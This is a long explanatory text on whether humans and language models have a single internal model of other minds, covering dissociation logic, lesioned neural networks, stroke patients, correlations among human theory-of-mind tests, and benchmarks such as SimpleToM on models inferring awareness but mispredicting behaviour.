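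Even this isn't enough if a single change can improve one score and reduce the other. For example, three-year-olds typically pass only the true-belief story, while many five-year-olds pass only the false-belief story. Both scores could depend on one variable, such as a growing tendency to answer that Sally will go to the wrong place.

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner therefore proposed a stricter requirement in 1988, the reversed association. Scores on the two tasks must move in opposite directions between some groups and in the same direction between others. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) agree with them that this pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. If ten-year-olds do better than five-year-olds on both belief stories, then the three ages together show a reversed association. No single variable could produce it if each score only rises or only falls as the variable increases. But the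 second variable could be the suspicion of silly questions that Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür proposed, rather than a second model of minds.

Many published dissociations don't meet this stricter standard. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reanalysed results from nine papers cited as evidence for two types of reasoning, one intuitive and one reflective. They plotted average scores under one condition, such as time pressure, against scores without it, and tested whether the points could all lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls. If they could, one variable is enough to explain the results. At most six of the 16 tests ruled this out, and only if individual scores varied less than is usual in such experiments. The dissociations were therefore weaker evidence than they looked, although people may still have two types of reasoning,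 because a test with few participants can easily miss a second variable.

### One network with opposite impairments

An argument from behaviour alone can't establish what is inside a system, so it helps to damage a system whose design is known. Plaut did this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using an artificial neural network that Plaut and Shallice had described in *Deep dyslexia* (1993). The network had no separate components for different kinds of word.

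The network converts a word's spelling into its meaning and then into its pronunciation. In the first half, 32 units that represent letters send signals to ten intermediate units, which send signals to 98 units that represent features of meaning, such as having legs or involving money. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and move an approximate meaning towards the exact one. The second half works similarly and ends in 61 units for speech sounds. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". The concrete words averaged 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7.

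They then removed connections at random, 50 times for each location and amount of damage. The table gives the percentage of words the network still read correctly after two kinds of damage.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letter units to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

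This is a double dissociation, and it crosses over between the two kinds of damage, as Shallice required. Two human patients show a similar pattern. Bullinaria reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that one read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while the other read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words.

The network produces this pattern because it uses the same parts to different extents for the two kinds of word. Concrete words have many features, so they strongly engage the clean-up units, and the network can often still read them after damage to the direct path from spelling to meaning. Abstract words have few features, so the clean-up units help little and the network depends more on the direct path. It can therefore still read many abstract words when most of the clean-up connections are gone.

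Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mainly about the word "module". The two damaged places do different jobs, and in simulations without such a division of labour, he and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations disappeared when the networks were large enough. So double dissociations may be good evidence that a system has parts with different jobs. But this network did not have separate systems for concrete and abstract words, although someone might conclude from the scores that it did.

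A single internal model of other minds would have separate parts for working out what Sally believes and what she wants. Damage might impair either part and spare the other, even if the system used the same two parts in every social situation. A double dissociation between belief tasks and desire tasks is therefore no evidence against a single model. A dissociation between two tasks that both depend on Sally's belief would be harder to reconcile with a single model.

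Individual cases need extra caution, because random damage of the same size in the same place can have different effects. Malharin and colleagues trained ten copies of a simpler network and made ten damaged versions of each, for a total of 100 simulated patients. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the patients did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage a few showed the opposite pattern. Damage to the connections among the meaning units nearly always lowered performance on concrete words more.

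They counted even small differences between the two kinds of word, so some of the exceptions may be little more than noise. Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that apparent double dissociations in their own network were just the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers who examine many patients and publish the two most extreme cases can find a double dissociation in a single system. Someone who tries hundreds of prompts on a language model and reports the two most striking failures has the same problem.

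### Beliefs, pictures and strokes

The best-known dissociation in research on theory of mind is between tasks about false beliefs and tasks about out-of-date pictures. In *Domain specificity in conceptual development*, Leslie and Thaiss (1992) gave both kinds of task to autistic children and to typically developing four-year-olds. According to a Macmillan textbook, the autistic children did much better with pictures than with beliefs, which is the pattern Bloom and German describe, while the four-year-olds did better with beliefs.

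Leslie (2000) explains autism by proposing that people have a dedicated processor for representing mental states. But even if the false-belief task requires an ability that the picture task doesn't, the results don't show that people use it for every task about beliefs. The review *Autism* notes that some autistic people consistently pass false-belief tasks.

Treating autism like an injury is also a problem. Davies explains that inferences from brain damage normally assume that everyone starts with the same mental components, and that damage removes some without adding new ones. An autistic child has not lost a component that worked earlier, and she may have developed different ways of doing both tasks. Comparisons between two language models have the same weakness, since different training may have given them different components.

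Adults who have had strokes fit the assumptions better. *The left temporo-parietal junction is necessary for representing someone else's belief* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues, 2004) reports tests on three patients, aged 55, 62 and 70. Their strokes, six to eight years earlier, had damaged an area towards the back of the left side of the brain.

One of the tasks used videos to reduce the effect of language problems. A woman watches a man put an object in one of two boxes, but the patient can't see which. The woman leaves, the man swaps the boxes, and she comes back and points to one. To find the object, the patient has to realise that the woman is mistaken and choose the other box. The patient doesn't know where the object is until she has worked out what the woman believes, so her failure can't be explained by difficulty suppressing her own knowledge of the location, a common explanation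 for failure. In the memory-control videos, the woman points before she leaves, so the patient has to keep track of the swap but doesn't need to infer a false belief.

None of the three patients got more than nine of the 12 false-belief videos right, but all three got all 12 control videos right. They also did no better than chance on the false-belief questions about 12 spoken stories. The youngest patient, PF, made no mistakes on the other questions about those stories, including one about where the milk carton would be if nobody had finished the milk. That question required her to think about a situation that wasn't real, but not about anyone's belief.

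This single dissociation is fairly persuasive because the controls are so similar to the belief trials. But the results are better evidence that the patients had difficulty reasoning about beliefs than that they had lost the ability altogether. The patients needed ten correct answers out of 12 to score significantly above chance, and someone who gets such questions right 75% of the time would fall short of that 61% of the time. PF also did worse than every comparison participant on a test of updating working memory, which might have hurt her more on the belief trials than on the controls.

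The patients failed on both the videos and the stories, as we would expect if the two tasks used the same representation of belief. But one stroke could also damage two separate systems that lie close together in the brain.

### Competence and performance

Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues later described two patients with damage in nearly the same area. Neither took another person's belief into account unless the experimenters explicitly told them to say what that person thought. On a test without this instruction, they would have seemed unable to represent beliefs at all.

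Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf note that a student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite knowing the subject because of anxiety. So a child might have an internal model of other minds and still fail a test of it because the story was too long, the question was confusing, or her attention wandered.

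Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should consider whether machines, too, can fail a test despite having the ability it measures, because their strange failures may be superficial. Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) applies this point to the demands a test makes beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a language model with no training in following instructions may not answer a false-belief question in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Human participants also often get instructions and practice trials that the language models don't.

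Language models and people should be held to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing other creatures' actual performance with an idealised version of our own. A language model that gets 90% of the belief questions right may look deficient if we assume that people would get them all right, but people given the same questions might do no better, especially when tired.

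But a defender can use this argument to excuse any failure. They can say that a long story overloaded the system's memory, that a short one was too vague, or that the system was distracted when it failed a clear one. A defender who finds a new excuse after each failure is doing what Halina accused the sceptics about chimpanzees of doing, fitting the explanation to the results after seeing them.

The excuse is testable only if it predicts something else. If memory is the problem, the system should make more errors on longer stories, do badly on matched questions that aren't about beliefs, and improve when given a written summary of the events. If it still fails belief questions about a three-sentence story, with the story in front of it, and gets the matched questions right, then memory is a bad explanation. The defender can propose another one, but should say in advance what result would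 count against it.

Some excuses for a failure also undermine the claim they are meant to protect. Suppose a system reasons well about beliefs in kitchens and badly about beliefs in offices, and its defender says that it has a general model but can't apply it in offices. If shorter stories and clearer questions don't help, calling the model general means little. A memory limit is separate from the internal model, but the system has one model only if it can use the same representation in both places.

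### A dissociation that would count

The following experiment could provide good evidence against a shared representation. An experimenter writes 100 stories in which Sally may or may not be wrong about where the chocolate is. For each story, the experimenter asks a language model where Sally will look and where she will tell Ben the chocolate is, assuming she is honest. Both answers depend on what Sally believes, and because both questions are asked about the same stories, differences in plot or length can't explain a difference in scores.

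The questions should be about equally long and have the same possible answers. They should also be equally difficult for the language model being tested, and questions that people find equally easy may not be. The experimenter can check this, for example, by writing a version of each question in which the story states Sally's belief outright. If the model gets 95% right on both versions, it can handle the wording and format of each question.

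Now suppose that on the original stories it gets 80 of the "look" questions right and only 60 of the "tell" questions. Quite different patterns of correct answers could produce those totals.

| Result for each story | One shared difficulty | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 48 |
| Only "look" right | 22 | 32 |
| Only "tell" right | 2 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 8 |

In the "shared difficulty" column, the language model fails the easier "look" question in 20 stories, and in 18 of those it also fails the harder "tell" question. We would expect this if the model sometimes misjudges Sally's belief, which makes both answers wrong, and if the "tell" question is a bit harder for some other reason. In that case, the dissociation in the averages is no better evidence of two systems than the damaged knee is.

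In the "unrelated errors" column, it fails the "tell" question in eight of those 20 stories, or 40%, the same as its failure rate overall, so getting one question wrong doesn't predict getting the other wrong. It also answers the harder question correctly but not the easier one in 12 stories, which a simple difference in difficulty can't explain.

Unrelated errors don't prove that a language model uses a separate rule for each question. It might represent Sally's belief correctly every time but make random slips when turning that belief into an answer, and those errors would be unrelated too. An experimenter can test for this by asking each question many times and rewording it. Random slips will land on different stories each time, while a model with separate rules should keep failing on the same ones.

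The sceptic should also specify the rule before seeing the results. For example, the language model might answer "tell" questions with the chocolate's real location because characters in stories usually say true things. Then its errors on those questions should occur only when Sally is wrong, and they should name the real location. A defender who blames memory should expect errors mainly in the longer stories, on both questions. If the errors match the sceptic's prediction and not the defender's, and adding reminders to the stories doesn't remove them, we can reasonably conclude that the two answers don't depend on a shared representation of Sally's belief.

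Even then, the language model might use one representation to predict where people look, what surprises them and whom they warn, and a separate rule only for what they say. To show that it had no internal model at all, the experimenter would have to find the same kind of separation between most of the tasks that depend on belief.

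## Whether human theory-of-mind tests measure one ability

The experiment with 100 stories tests for a shared representation inside one language model. To study people, psychologists more often give several tests to a large group and check whether the same people do well on all of them. If each person uses one internal model of other minds, and some people's models are better than others', someone who does well on one test should usually do well on the rest.

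Psychologists measure how closely scores on two tests are related with the correlation, *r*. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they show no such tendency. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one score that you can predict from the other, so a correlation of 0.5 means 25% and one of 0.2 means 4%.

### Correlations near zero

For *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave preschoolers, school-aged children and adults a range of theory-of-mind tests. Scores varied widely on every test, but at all three ages, doing well on one test did not predict doing well on another. For example, children's scores on false-belief tasks were not significantly related to whether they understood that people can hide their emotions. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins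 and Feng, 2024) reports that the correlations among the adults ranged from −0.115 to 0.125.

Much of the other evidence comes from two popular tests. In Strange Stories, a character says something that isn't literally true, such as a joke or a white lie, and the test-taker explains why. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the test-taker looks at photographs of people's eyes and picks which of four words describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, found an average correlation of 0.089 between the two tests across 27 samples. Their 99.9% confidence interval, from −0.001 to 0.178, just includes zero, but the more usual 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.14. The scores are therefore probably related, though each predicts less than 1% of the variation in the other.

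*Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies that used 75 different measures and found more mixed results. Of 93 correlations between measures, 63 reached 0.19, a typical value in research on differences between people. About a third fell short, even though Yeung and colleagues used the largest correlation when a study reported several between the same two measures.

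### Tests that go together

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying variables, or factors, that could explain a set of correlations. If theory-of-mind tests all measured one ability, a single factor should explain most of the correlations among them.

In 2016 Christopher Osterhaus and colleagues found three factors in a study of 466 children in second to fourth grade. The first covered complicated false-belief stories, Strange Stories and the Eyes test. The second covered reasoning about ambiguous information, and the third covered recognising when somebody breaks a social rule. Yeung and colleagues also cite studies of children and adolescents that found a single factor. Children's scores therefore seem to have more structure than Warnell and Redcay's results suggest, although researchers disagree about how many factors there are.

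Montgomery and colleagues gave five measures to 207 students with an average age of 19. Three of them formed one factor: a test of what one character thinks another believes, Strange Stories, and a set of short animations in which two triangles move as if one were coaxing or mocking the other. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti had argued that people can interpret such animations from movement alone, without representing anyone's thoughts, so they would not have expected the animations to group with the other two. The remaining measures, a short version of the Eyes test and a four-question self-assessment, formed a second factor with no obvious interpretation.

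The strongest correlation in the study was 0.27, between Strange Stories and the test of beliefs about beliefs. It was still 0.26 after Montgomery's team controlled for vocabulary, socioeconomic status and executive function (the ability to resist distractions, keep things in mind and switch between rules). The team did not report a factor analysis with these controls, but they changed the correlations among the three tests so little that the factor would probably still have appeared.

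This is some evidence that tests have more in common when they require people to explain or predict what characters do. But the other two correlations in the group were only 0.18 and 0.19. In an earlier study of 107 children aged 7 to 13, Hayward and Homer found a correlation of 0.06 between Strange Stories and a similar false-belief test. Many of their participants also failed to understand some of the stories.

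Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, compared theory of mind with intelligence in 203 adults, who took three theory-of-mind tests, three tests of solving new problems and three tests of vocabulary and knowledge. The theory-of-mind tests were the Eyes test, a set of stories in which the reader has to spot upsetting remarks, and the director task (described below). These three tests correlated with each other at 0.17, 0.18 and 0.24. Each correlated more strongly, at between 0.32 and 0.41, with a test of completing patterns of shapes.

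A statistical model with a separate theory-of-mind factor fitted these data hardly better than one that treated the theory-of-mind tests as extra tests of problem-solving. Its first version implied correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible. Navarro concludes that the tests measure several abilities related to intelligence but distinct from it. The results support the claim that there are several abilities better than the claim that they are distinct from intelligence.

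### What unreliable tests do to a correlation

Two tests can have a low correlation because they measure different things, or because they measure the same thing badly. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If both tests are imperfect, then on average

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

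Lucky guesses and lapses of attention lower the correlation between two tests because those on one test are unrelated to those on the other. They spread out each set of scores without making the two sets more likely to rise and fall together, and a correlation is measured relative to that spread.

Suppose the abilities behind two tests have a true correlation of 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The expected correlation between the scores is 0.6 × √0.3, or 0.33. The first ability would predict 36% of the variation in the second, but scores on the first test would predict only 11% of the variation in scores on the second.

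Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates the true correlation. The table shows this estimate for several pairs of tests. The estimate for the average across 27 samples uses a reliability of 0.68 for both tests, the typical value Yeung and colleagues found.

| Tests compared | Source | Observed *r* | Reliabilities | Corrected *r* |
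|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories and beliefs about beliefs | Montgomery and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.48, 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Strange Stories and triangle animations | Montgomery and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Strange Stories and Eyes test | Montgomery and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Strange Stories and Eyes test, 27 samples | Gernsbacher and Yergeau | 0.089 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.13 |
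| Eyes test and upsetting remarks | Navarro | 0.24 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Letter puzzles and number puzzles | Navarro | 0.49 | 0.77, 0.85 | 0.61 |

The correction raises the correlation in the first row considerably, to 0.47, which is not far below the 0.61 for two tests that psychologists generally accept as measures of one kind of problem-solving. But it also magnifies sampling error. With about 200 students, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.69, even if we treat the reliabilities as exact.

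Unreliability can't fully explain the low correlations, because correcting for it only raises the average across 27 samples to 0.13. Yeung and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the eight most popular adult measures. Correcting for unreliability raised the number of correlations of at least 0.19 from 18 to 21 out of 27. Two studies found much higher correlations, 0.43 and 0.54, between the Eyes test and a test that uses cartoon stories, and correction raises these to 0.65 and 0.81. Someone who read only those two studies might well conclude that the tests measure one ability.

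### Tests that nearly everyone passes

The attenuation formula doesn't correct for tests that are too easy. Suppose 100 people take two tests that measure the same ability without error and differ only in difficulty, so that 95 people pass the easy test and 50 pass the hard one.

| | Pass the hard test | Fail the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the easy test | 50 | 45 |
| Fail the easy test | 0 | 5 |

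Everyone who passes the hard test also passes the easy one, as we would expect if both measured one ability. But the correlation between the two tests is only 0.23. The easy test barely distinguishes stronger participants from weaker ones, because 95 people have the same score on it.

Ceiling effects, where many people score at or near the maximum, are common in adult theory-of-mind tests. Yeung and colleagues found that the average score was above 85% of the maximum on at least one part of 29 of the 59 measures with suitable data. These included Strange Stories, at 87%. Many of the measures were designed to find differences between adults with and without a clinical diagnosis, and some were borrowed from research on children. Only 26 of all 75 measures were designed to measure differences among adults in general.

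Easy questions can weaken the correlation between two tests. In *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence*, adults' scores on simple false-belief stories had a correlation of only 0.08 with their scores on an established picture-story test. The correlation was 0.37 for harder stories about what one person believes about another's beliefs. Nearly everyone got the simple stories right, which probably explains most of the difference.

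Children's scores on two tests can also have a low correlation because the abilities tested develop at different ages, even if one growing internal model supports both. In an experiment that Navarro describes, infants from about nine months, but not at six months, reacted differently to an adult who couldn't hand them a toy and one who didn't want to. In another experiment, two-year-olds helped an adult find an object that only the child could see, but 18-month-olds did not. Among children of a single age, nearly all would pass the first test or nearly all would fail the second, so the two sets of scores could have a low correlation. Ceiling effects explain Warnell and Redcay's results less convincingly, since scores varied widely on all of their tests.

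### A mechanism that everyone shares

Even perfect tests of suitable difficulty might reveal little about an internal model. Suppose every adult has the same model of other minds, and it works equally well in all of them. Strange Stories also requires careful reading, the Eyes test requires knowing words such as "pensive", and the director task requires concentration under time pressure. People differ in these skills, and someone who is good at one may not be good at the others. The three scores could then be unrelated even though everyone used the same model for every answer.

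A correlation depends only on what varies between people. Almost everyone needs their eyes both to read and to catch a ball, but good readers aren't necessarily good at catching. Sober's test for chimpanzees has the same limitation, because a chimpanzee that thought about its competitor on every trial would show no correlation between its choices of tunnel and trapdoor.

Montgomery and colleagues point out that typical adults all have the concepts of belief and desire, but differ in how fluently they apply them and how well they notice subtle cues. Good experiments can also make poor tests of individuals, because experimenters comparing two conditions prefer tasks on which everyone responds the same way. For example, the standard false-belief task reveals a great deal about how three-year-olds differ from five-year-olds, but almost nothing about how adults differ from one another.

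Scores on two theory-of-mind tests can be correlated even if the tests don't draw on a shared model of minds. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, whatever the tests are about. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, a study of visual perception, included two theory-of-mind tests. Scores on the Eyes test had a correlation of 0.42 with scores on Strange Stories about people's minds. Eyes test scores also had a correlation of 0.35 with scores on control stories about physical events, which require no theory of mind. The 89 participants included both children and adults, so age may explain part of each correlation.

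Vocabulary is another likely cause of correlations between theory-of-mind tests. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite studies in which vocabulary accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Strange Stories scores, and others in which vocabulary and grammar together accounted for nearly half of the variation in Eyes scores. A correlation between two tests is weaker evidence of a shared theory-of-mind ability the more similar the tests are in their language.

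In the Eyes test, choosing "worried" for a pair of eyes doesn't require working out what the person believes or how she will act on that belief. Some researchers think the test measures emotion recognition. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties* (Higgins, Ross and colleagues, 2022) bases its conclusion on a large, representative American sample. The correlation of 0.089 is therefore good evidence that psychologists shouldn't treat the Eyes test and Strange Stories as interchangeable, but much weaker evidence against a single internal model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

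Yeung and colleagues suggest using several tests for each proposed part of theory of mind, such as understanding beliefs and understanding desires. Tests of the same part should form a factor, and the factors should correlate with each other. Studies of executive function have found this pattern, with separate but related factors for resisting impulses, switching between tasks and updating memory. To show that the common element was specific to minds, researchers would also need matched tests about physical events.

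This would still detect a shared model only if the model's quality varied between people. A more direct test would be to ask each person several questions that depend on the same belief and check whether they tend to get them wrong together, as in the experiment with 100 stories. Correlations across language models, discussed with the evidence from inside their networks, need the same caution as correlations across people.

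### People who ignore what others can see

Infants' performance seems to be uneven too. In the title of a 2017 paper, Diane Poulin-Dubois and Jessica Yott described their results as "disunity in performance across paradigms". But infants can't answer questions, so experimenters measure where they look or whether they offer help, usually over a few trials. Individual scores are probably unreliable, so a lack of correlation between scores on different tasks would be weak evidence that infants use separate rules.

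The evidence from adults is more awkward. Boaz Keysar and colleagues devised the director task in about 2000, and *Theory of Mind Measurements and Mechanisms* (Navarro Garcia, 2021) describes a computer version. The participant sees eight objects on a shelf with 16 compartments. A cartoon director stands behind the shelf and asks for objects one at a time. Some compartments are closed at the back, so only the participant can see into them.

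Suppose the shelf holds three cups and the director asks for "the small cup". The smallest is in a closed compartment, so the right answer is the smaller of the two cups the director can see. Participants have already seen the shelf from the director's side, and the experimenters have told them that the director can't see into the closed compartments. Participants have five seconds to respond to each request.

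Adults in Navarro's sample were right on 59% of these critical trials, compared with 94% of control trials in which no hidden object fitted the request better. Scores on the critical trials varied so widely that some people must have allowed for the director's view on most trials while others rarely did.

The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal. Yeung and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97% in two studies where the request could refer to either a hidden or a visible object, but 58% in another study where the request depended on comparing objects, like "the small cup". Comparative requests require the participant to reject an object that fits the words better than the right answer does.

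Some of the mistakes may come from difficulty following a rule, which has little to do with minds. A control version has no director, and participants are told to ignore any object in a compartment with a red background, so they follow a similar rule without considering anyone's point of view. Iroise Dumontheil, Ian Apperly and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore used this kind of control in 2010 with participants aged 7 to 27. People of all ages made mistakes with the director. Adults did better than older teenagers when there was a director, but no better when there wasn't. This suggests that using someone else's point of view takes more than the ability to follow a rule, and that it keeps improving after that ability has levelled off.

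Adults also let their own knowledge affect their predictions about other people. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, participants who knew where an object was hidden thought it less likely that someone else would look in the wrong place. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age (2021)* reports false-belief errors at every age, with little change across the lifespan. These errors did not correlate with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once we know the answer. Both seem to involve failing to set aside what we know, so this is another case where people who make one mistake don't reliably make a similar one.

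Participants in the director task know which compartments the director can't see into, but many don't use that knowledge when they pick a cup. They may have an internal model that takes effort to apply, so they sometimes fall back on the easier habit of choosing the object that best fits the words. Or they may usually interpret requests by a separate rule and use the model only when something goes wrong. The percentage of correct answers is consistent with either explanation.

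### The human baseline

If a language model was right about 94% of ordinary requests but only 59% of requests in which the speaker couldn't see one of the objects, a critic might well conclude that it had no consistent model of what other people see. The same reasoning would apply to the average adult in Navarro's study. So either a single internal model doesn't require full consistency, or these adults don't have one.

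The right baseline for this comparison is how often one person's answers fit together, across different situations and between predictions and explanations. The low correlations between tests don't measure this. If everyone in a group gets about 90% on every test, the small differences between them may be random, and the correlations may be close to zero even though each person performs consistently. The director task provides some of this information because it compares the same people on very similar trials, but most correlational studies don't.

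Researchers can test whether a language model is less consistent than people by giving both the same questions under the same conditions. But even if the language model were as consistent as people, that wouldn't show that it has a single internal model, because people might use several methods themselves. Andrews's pluralism and Apperly and Butterfill's theory of two systems both allow for this.

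Human scores can't set the pass mark for a test of whether a system has a single model. Lowering the standard until most adults pass would not make passing proof of a single model. Requiring perfect scores would also be a mistake, because a system can have one model and not always use it. A model can be more or less unified, so it is better to ask which answers depend on the same representation, in people as well as machines.

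Equal scores on the director task could also have different causes. An adult who picks the wrong cup had five seconds to respond and may have been distracted by the smallest cup. A language model that makes the same mistake had the whole description of the shelf and no time limit, so its error needs a different explanation.

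## Language models that infer a belief but do not use it

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests whether language models use what they infer about other people's knowledge. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues asked 21 models three questions about each of 1,147 very short stories.

In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The awareness question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The behaviour question is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. For the judgment question, the model is told that she paid and has to say whether that was reasonable. The right answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

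Each story has two sentences, one stating a fact the character can't know and one describing what the character does. The stories don't use words like "see" and "notice", so a language model has to infer, for example, that Mary can't see into a closed can. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws, locked phones and cheating on another floor.

Four language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and crowdworkers checked them. Only 19 of the 100 people who took the qualifying test passed. Three workers judged whether each story's hidden fact was unusual, whether the character would be unlikely to notice it, and whether each of the two actions made sense only for someone who didn't know the fact or only for someone who did. One "no" from any worker was enough to reject a story, and about a third of the stories were kept.

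### Right about awareness, wrong about behaviour

The table gives the percentage of right answers for seven of the language models. Guessing would get 50% on each question.

| Language model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
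| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Ten of the 21 models scored above 95% on awareness, and seven of those ten scored more than 30 points lower on behaviour. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview predicted behaviour best, but its successor, o1, scored only 58.8%. Judgment scores were lower still. Llama scored 10%, which means it called Mary's choice unreasonable nearly every time.

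GPT-5 got the awareness question wrong in about 17 stories and the behaviour question wrong in about 408. So in at least 391 stories, it correctly said that the character didn't know something and then predicted that the character would act on it.

Gu and colleagues also had people answer all three questions for 50 of the stories. People's accuracy stayed high on every question and fell much less than GPT-5's.

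### What helped

Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help on three of the language models. Each cell of the table shows the behaviour score, then the judgment score.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Told to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
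| Reminded of its own answer to the awareness question | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Reminder and awareness instruction together | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

Thinking step by step didn't help much by itself, because the steps often left out what the character knew. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would mainly be concerned about safety, keep away and call animal control. It accounted for the neighbour not knowing about the snake only when the prompt told it to consider what each person was aware of.

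### Whether the gap counts against a single internal model

Gu and colleagues conclude that inferring what someone knows and using it are "decoupled" abilities in these language models. If one internal model produced both answers, we might expect them to be consistent. But the gap could have several other explanations.

When one of a story's two sentences is about mouldy chips, readers expect the mould to matter. The wrong answer also repeats the story's most striking words. Language models learn by predicting how text continues, so they may favour an ending in which somebody finds the mould. Scores well below 50% support this explanation, because they can't come from guessing. GPT-3.5 picked the wrong action more than nine times out of ten. Most people predict the right action despite these cues, though, so a good reasoner should be able to do so too.

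The behaviour question may also be harder because it requires an extra step. The reminder roughly tests this, as stating Sally's belief outright did in the experiment with 100 stories. When reminded of the awareness answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.9% of the behaviour questions right, so the extra step can't have been much of an obstacle for it. GPT-4o still got 17% wrong, so difficulty may partly explain its results.

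The judgment scores are less informative, because a language model can correctly infer what someone knows and still differ from the official answer about what is reasonable. In one story, a coworker who can't see William's infected spider bite invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. The official answer is that this is reasonable. One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's objections was that the coworker shouldn't assume enthusiasm, which is fair whether or not the coworker knows about the bite. The crowdworkers' four checks didn't cover the judgment questions. But ambiguity probably explains only a minority of the errors, because the right prompts brought all three scores above 90%.

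The most plausible explanation of the reminder's effect is that the language models could infer the right belief but didn't retrieve it when they predicted behaviour. David Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton were fragmented in a similar way. A reminder wouldn't help nearly as much if the language models lacked information about how ignorance affects behaviour. So the gap between inferring beliefs and predicting behaviour is only weak evidence against a single internal model. It is better evidence that such a model, if there is one, is poorly connected to the process that predicts behaviour. A representation of what Mary knows unifies a language model's reasoning less if it informs predictions only after a reminder than if it always informs them.

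The awareness scores don't establish that the language models represented what Mary knows, because every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the hidden fact. A language model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Gu and colleagues left out characters who know the fact because a right answer about them could come from the state of the world alone. That is true of each such story, but including some would show whether a language model gives the same answer regardless of what the character knows, which is one purpose of the true-belief control.

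*Jev-ToM*, a follow-up from October 2026, reports tests of an AI model called Jev and four others on 400 behaviour questions, half of them from SimpleToM. Most of Jev's improvement came from seeing the related question about the character's mental state, without an answer. Adding Jev's own answer helped a bit more, mainly on SimpleToM, where accuracy reached 88.5%. But replacing that answer with a fixed "no" produced the same choices, so Jev didn't need to infer anything about the particular character to benefit from the added question and answer. Three of the other models did worse with their own answers added than with no help.

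SimpleToM also tests reasoning only from what people know to what they do, so it doesn't test consistency. Muchovej and colleagues tested consistency on GPT-4o.

### Newer language models

The newest language model in the SimpleToM study was GPT-5, from August 2025. The gap hasn't disappeared since then, but its size varies widely between models. *DialToM* (April 2026) compares how well 14 language models infer speakers' mental states from a conversation with how well they use those states to forecast what comes next. All 14 were worse at forecasting in all three kinds of conversation. The study measures the gap with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The gap was at least 0.87 for DeepSeek V3 but between 0.24 and 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only 0.11 in one kind of conversation because it was close to guessing on both tasks.

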